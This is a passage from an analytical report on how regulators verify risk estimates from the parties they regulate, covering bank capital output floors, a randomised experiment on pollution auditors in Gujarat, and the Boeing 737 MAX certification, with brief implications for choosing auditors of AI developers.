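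The main objection to a floor is that it makes the rules less sensitive to risk. Once a bank is at the floor, replacing a risky loan with a safer one doesn't reduce its capital requirement unless the standard formula also distinguishes between them. The bank then has a reason to prefer the risky loan, which pays more interest. Critics made the same complaint about the fixed categories of the first Basel standards, and regulators introduced banks' own models partly in response.

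Whether a floor is worth this drawback depends on how informative the lowest estimates are. In the German data, loans with lower estimates did default less often, so the estimates were partly informative. But they greatly exaggerated how safe the safest loans were, and a floor set at the right level would mostly remove that exaggeration. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules for this reason. They also doubt that models supplied by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those models too.

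Countries are introducing the output floor at different speeds, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes implementation in the EU, UK and US as fragmented. EU law set the floor at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030. The UK announced in January 2025 that it would postpone its version of the standards until January 2027.

The largest American banks already had to calculate their capital requirement using both their own models and a standard formula, then meet the higher figure. A low estimate therefore gained them little whenever the formula gave the higher figure. On 19 March 2026, US regulators proposed new capital rules for banks of all sizes, according to a blog published by Columbia Law School.

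## Pollution audits in Gujarat

Floors and penalties leave the estimate to the applicant. A regulator can instead require an outsider to do the measuring, but this may achieve little if the applicant picks the outsider. A randomised experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India, tested whether it matters who picks. Pollution suits such a test because a second team can check a reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later.

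In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gas, and reported the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards in the rules. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

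Audit prices were a sign that the safeguards were not working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the readings unreliable and gave the reports little more than a formal review.

### The experiment

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them kept hiring their own auditors, and the other 233 came under a new system.

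Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

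Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at a sample of the factories that hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where factories hired their own auditors, 93% of the reported readings were within the limit, and 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 41% were within the limit and 19% were in that range. Even if every reading the auditors reported as over the limit was correct, at least 56% of the readings they reported as within the limit should have been above it.

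The audits show a cluster of readings just below the limit, but the backchecks don't. Both would show it if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most of them could just meet, so neither of these innocent explanations fits.

The backchecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to take a proper sample. Shrinkage could not correct such reports, because a regulator that receives nearly the same figure for clean and dirty factories cannot tell them apart, even if it gets the average right.

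The next table covers all the air and water pollutants in the comparison. The right-hand column shows the figures for factories that hired their own auditors plus the estimated effects of the reform.

| Share of readings | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to the backcheck | 56% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to the auditor | 37% | 18% |
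| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to the backcheck | 10% | 9% |

The gap between the first two rows fell from 29 percentage points to 5, so the new system eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some misreporting continued. For suspended particles, 39% of the auditors' readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

Auditors hired by the factory reported pollution that was 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new system removed nearly 70% of this understatement. The selection effect cannot explain the original understatement, because the comparison includes readings both above and below the limit, and honest errors should roughly cancel out across all of them.

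The improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, such firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned them than when the factory had hired them. A direct comparison of the same firms' errors also suggests that they reported more accurately when assigned, but that difference could be due to chance.

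### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories, including those that had not submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. The evidence is stronger for water, since the fall in air pollution was small and could be due to chance.

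The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider these readings genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest factories cut their pollution much. This fits the regulator's use of penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face either penalty, even if its reading was accurate.

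### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every factory under the new system got the same package. There were too few factories to test the parts separately.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would do little on their own. An auditor whom nobody checked could keep a higher fee without measuring anything. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the backchecks. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the samples. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

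Accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. When the experiment began, reported pollution was about 0.22 standard deviations higher under the new system than in the comparison group, so the other parts of the system had an effect without accuracy pay. Reported pollution then declined, probably because factories were polluting less. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group.

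This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors, and the number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. They also used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would measure accuracy, which may have had its own effect. The jump was measured in reported pollution rather than in auditors' errors, because the comparison group had no backchecks in the first year to reveal those errors.

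The evidence that backchecks improved reporting on their own is weaker. In the comparison group, auditors reported more accurately if a factory they audited had recently been backchecked, perhaps because they realised someone might check the next one too.

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors chose the auditors of their municipalities' accounts until a 2011 law introduced a random draw. Each municipality switched when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare municipalities that switched early with those that switched later. Debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%. The effects were larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and so could still hope for reappointment.

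The reform also brought in many auditors who were new to municipal work and set minimum experience requirements for larger municipalities, so the random draw was not the only change. Vannutelli measured municipal finances, not the accuracy of the audit reports. Still, the results suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party can make a difference without all the measures used in Gujarat.

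### Random and targeted inspections

Alongside the audit experiment, the same researchers studied the regulator's own inspections. In an experiment with 960 factories, they doubled the inspection rate for some and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, according to J-PAL's summary of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The paper reports that compliance rose only slightly.

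The regulator usually concentrated its inspections on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. These could receive ten a year, while half of all factories received fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, attributes this to the costs of regulation falling mainly on extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to find.

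Random assignment is therefore useful for choosing auditors but a poor way to choose which factories to inspect for violations. A regulator still needs some random inspections to measure how much factories understate their pollution on average, because inspections aimed at the worst factories would exaggerate that average. The Gujarat regulator would also have benefited from better figures, since the study found that its information about pollution was poor.

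### What governments adopted

The regulator's leaders approved a reform in 2012, but they needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and factories pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the on-site backchecks had still not started by 2019. Officials examined the audit reports instead. 3ie, which supported the experiment, suggests that the reasons may be a lack of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors.

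Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees but left out the two parts of the package for which the experiment offers some separate evidence, one of which was accuracy pay. The full package cut false reports by 80%, but the reduced version may not have the same effect.

The Indian states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered systems similar to Gujarat's but changed nothing, and in 2019 their rules still let factories certify their own compliance. The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the Gujarat experiment in guidance on independent verification.

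India's national government published its Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. The rules set up a register of certified auditors and provide for assigning them at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that the rules leave the fees and the method of assignment to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

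Gujarat has also begun using sensors that send live readings of particle emissions to the regulator. Three of the four researchers helped evaluate a market in Surat where factories with these sensors traded emission permits. J-PAL reports that participating factories reduced emissions by 20% to 30% compared with factories under the ordinary rules. Because the comparison group was also installing the sensors, the result is evidence that the market reduced emissions, but it does not show the effect of the sensors alone.

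### When a third-party audit is independent

Gujarat's original auditors were third parties who could lose their certificates for false reporting. But the factories hired them and could replace them, so their readings were not independent estimates. Limiting auditors to three years with one factory did not solve this, because the factory also chose the next auditor.

Laws often use "independent" more loosely. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which cites the Gujarat experiment, notes that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act called auditors independent even though the audited company would choose and pay them. Most of the audit laws for AI developers also let the developer choose the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and clients, and limits on the other services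 auditors sell to clients. These measures would reduce some conflicts, but the client could still replace the auditor.

The source of auditors' pay may matter less than who controls it. In the experiment the money came from a central fund, whereas Gujarat's factories now pay a fixed fee. A factory that cannot choose the auditor or change the fee has no ordinary way to reward a favourable reading, although it could still offer a bribe. Backchecks make a bribe riskier for the auditor, as long as the backcheckers stay honest. Duflo and colleagues note that backcheckers might start to collude with auditors over a period longer than the two-year experiment.

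### Cost, expertise and secrets

Independent audits cost more, in part because they include work that auditors had been skipping. Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because their estimate of what factories spent on reducing pollution covers only equipment.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that public appointment of auditors adds bureaucracy, which could delay audits and limit the supply of auditors. In Gujarat, however, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed in both years, probably because the fee covered the cost of the work.

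AI evaluation has a smaller pool of experts than pollution auditing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that auditors may come from a narrow group and may lack the knowledge or capacity to test rigorously. It still proposes early model access for auditors whom the developer did not select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* predicts that public appointment would draw on a wider range of skills and encourage more people to acquire them. This would take time, and until then a random draw from three or four organisations would often assign a developer the same auditor again.

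Frequent reassignment also wastes what an auditor has learned about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors take a long time to understand a client, and Italy's randomly chosen auditors serve three-year terms. Vannutelli found larger effects in Italy with more expert auditors, which suggests that a regulator may have to give up some knowledge to reduce bias.

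Secrecy is a more serious objection to letting regulators choose auditors for AI than for pollution. An inspector can sample a factory's waste water without learning much about its products, but an AI auditor may need model weights and internal test results. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* says that private auditors may get less access than a public body would, and may need security clearances if the evidence bears on national security. But developers that hire their own auditors already have to share confidential material with them, and a law can require the same access and confidentiality when the regulator chooses the auditor.

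## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have to estimate the probability of crashes that may never happen. Nobody can check these estimates by taking a second measurement, the way the researchers in Gujarat did with factory pollution. The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case of such an estimate going wrong. Two of the planes crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

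### Hazard classes and delegated findings

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, must certify a new design before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and puts each failure into a hazard class according to how bad its effects would be. The class determines how often the failure may happen. The usual limits are:

| Hazard class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
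|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The manufacturer then has to show that the failure will be rarer than its limit. The limit works like a licensing cut-off, except that the applicant also proposes which cut-off applies. Moving a failure from catastrophic to major raises the limit by a factor of 10,000.

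Boeing employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. These authorised representatives can find that a design meets the rules, but they depend on the company they check, as Gujarat's auditors did. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

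### How MCAS came to be rated "major"

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moves the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor shows that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft has two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

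Boeing rated this failure as major. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

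The right class therefore depended on how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance assumes a reaction time of four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said it had no duty to do so. The result was a good reason to test more pilots, although one slow reaction was not enough to estimate how often airline crews would react too slowly.

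Boeing's simulator tests also made the failure easier to recognise than it would be in flight, because the engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. On both accident flights, the faulty sensor set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not examine how pilots would cope with all of this at once, either in the tests or in the safety assessment.

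In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. JATR (2019), a review by an international panel of regulators, describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later told House staff he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The NTSB says that pilots tried the stronger version of MCAS in a simulator and that the hazard class stayed the same, while the House Transportation Committee says that Boeing failed to re-evaluate the system. Both accounts can be right, because Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not redone its analysis of single and multiple failures after the change. Boeing had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, but on the Lion Air flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

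A hazardous rating for MCAS would have required a fail-safe design with two channels, according to the aviation blog Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). The House Transportation Committee says the FAA would have looked harder at MCAS if Boeing had classified it as safety-critical. Within hours of Boeing approving the more powerful version, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They did not learn about that version until after the first crash. An authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight in 2016, but did not report those concerns to the FAA.

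This arrangement produces its own selection effect, because a regulator that concentrates on failures in the higher severity classes will tend to catch those the manufacturer rated too severely and miss those it rated too mildly.

It is harder to say whether Boeing's rating was an honest mistake. The assumptions behind it followed FAA guidance, and after the first crash Boeing and a draft FAA review concluded that the company had broken no rules. But in 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX. That discount could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million. The House report, written by the committee's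 Democratic staff, calls this a culture of concealment. The documents show that Boeing had a motive to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, but not that the engineers who rated the failure as major thought the rating was wrong.

### The FAA's own calculation

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. In December 2018, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), the FAA projected that if the MAX kept flying without a fix to MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life. That article gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, while the House report gives 30 years and puts the projected deaths at more than 2,900. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted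 ten or fewer fatal accidents.

The projection assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If 1 crew in 100 fails, the projected 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations over the fleet's life. If 1 in 10 failed, the same number of activations would cause about 154 crashes. The House Transportation Committee considers the FAA's assumption far too optimistic, given how Boeing's own test pilot had performed.

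The FAA's figures also show how a system could meet the standard for its class and still be much too dangerous. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the 1,540 false activations would occur at a rate of about 2 to 4 per million flight hours, depending on the fleet's assumed life. That is within the limit of 10 per million for a major failure. But the resulting crashes would occur at a rate of 24 to 36 per billion flight hours, and the limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 per billion. To meet that limit, no more than about 1 crew in 3,000 could fail to handle a false activation.

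An FAA review board in Seattle discussed the analysis on 11 December. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. Aerospace America reported that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended this decision by saying the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House staff he was not familiar with the details of the analysis.

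Waiting may have looked reasonable because the fleet was still small. With about 400 aircraft in service, the FAA's figures imply roughly a 2% chance of another crash in the seven months before July. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the chance would be nearly 20%. Boeing delivered almost 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. China, the EU and Canada had already acted when the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

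The FAA produced its own estimate but kept Boeing's weakest assumption, that pilots would reliably compensate for the failure.

### Why outcomes rarely settle the question

A regulator needs a very long record to confirm that a rare accident is as rare as the applicant claims. If a system has a probability p of an accident each year, the chance of n accident-free system-years (one system running for one year) is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

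n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

A regulator with ten licensed AI models would have to wait about 300 years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

Confirming that a failure causes fewer than one crash per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a crash. At 3,000 hours per aircraft per year, the projected MAX fleet would fly only about 430 to 650 million hours in its lifetime, so even a perfect record would not confirm a rate that low.

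Outcomes can show that a risk estimate was badly wrong, but only after accidents have happened. At the time of the grounding, the MAX had suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights, compared with one fatal crash per 10 million for the previous 737 model, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The MAX figure comes from industry officials using unofficial data. At these rates, an aircraft as safe as the previous model would have had about a 10% chance of at least one crash by then, but only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. Judging by the count alone, the first crash could plausibly have been bad luck, and FAA officials called it a "one-off" in February 2019.

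But the FAA had evidence besides the number of accidents, because it knew soon after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Investigating one accident can reveal a wrong assumption long before there are enough accidents to estimate a rate.

Penalties that depend on outcomes also come too late to prevent the first accident. In January 2021, more than two years after the Lion Air crash, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. As in the penalty formula for bank capital, even a large fine deters little if the underestimate is unlikely to be discovered.

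Regulators can test assumptions much sooner. If about 300 airline crews faced a realistic simulation of the sensor failure and all of them responded correctly, the FAA could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 crew in 100 would fail. About 30 crews would be enough to rule out, with the same confidence, a failure rate of 1 in 10. Crews who know they are in a test may react faster than they would in flight, so the results could be too favourable.

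It would take about 9,000 crews to show that fewer than 1 in 3,000 would fail, which is hardly practical. The manufacturer would do better to change the design so that safety depends less on the pilots, and the JATR review sets the same priority. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002.

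### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour for critical design features of airliners before it delegates findings on those features to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf. The Act also calls for rules requiring manufacturers to use realistic pilot reaction times and to update their safety assessments after significant design changes. These measures address the errors in the MCAS estimate fairly directly.

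The Act left delegation in place, and Boeing still pays the employees who act for the FAA. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on pay and furloughs. The FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments in August 2024. It renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025.

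There is too little evidence to judge whether estimates have become more accurate. Fatal design failures are rare, so a few years without a similar accident would be likely even if the estimates had not improved. Outcomes could not confirm the original estimates for the same reason.

### How far one failure can be generalised

The MAX attracted several official investigations because two aircraft crashed, so the case cannot show how often delegated estimates are too low. To find out, the FAA would have to recalculate a random sample of these estimates, including those for systems that have never caused an accident.

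Commercial aviation has a good overall safety record under delegation. Manufacturers' staff have made findings for the FAA for decades, and US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. The FAA also used delegated findings to certify the previous 737 model, which had one fatal crash per 10 million flights. Delegation therefore does not usually produce aircraft as dangerous as the original MAX.

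But this record also depends on well-trained pilots, backup systems, maintenance and air traffic control, which can prevent an accident even when an estimate is wrong. Before the fatal Lion Air flight, the aircraft had flown to Jakarta with the same sensor fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The flight landed safely, so it would count as a success in accident statistics.
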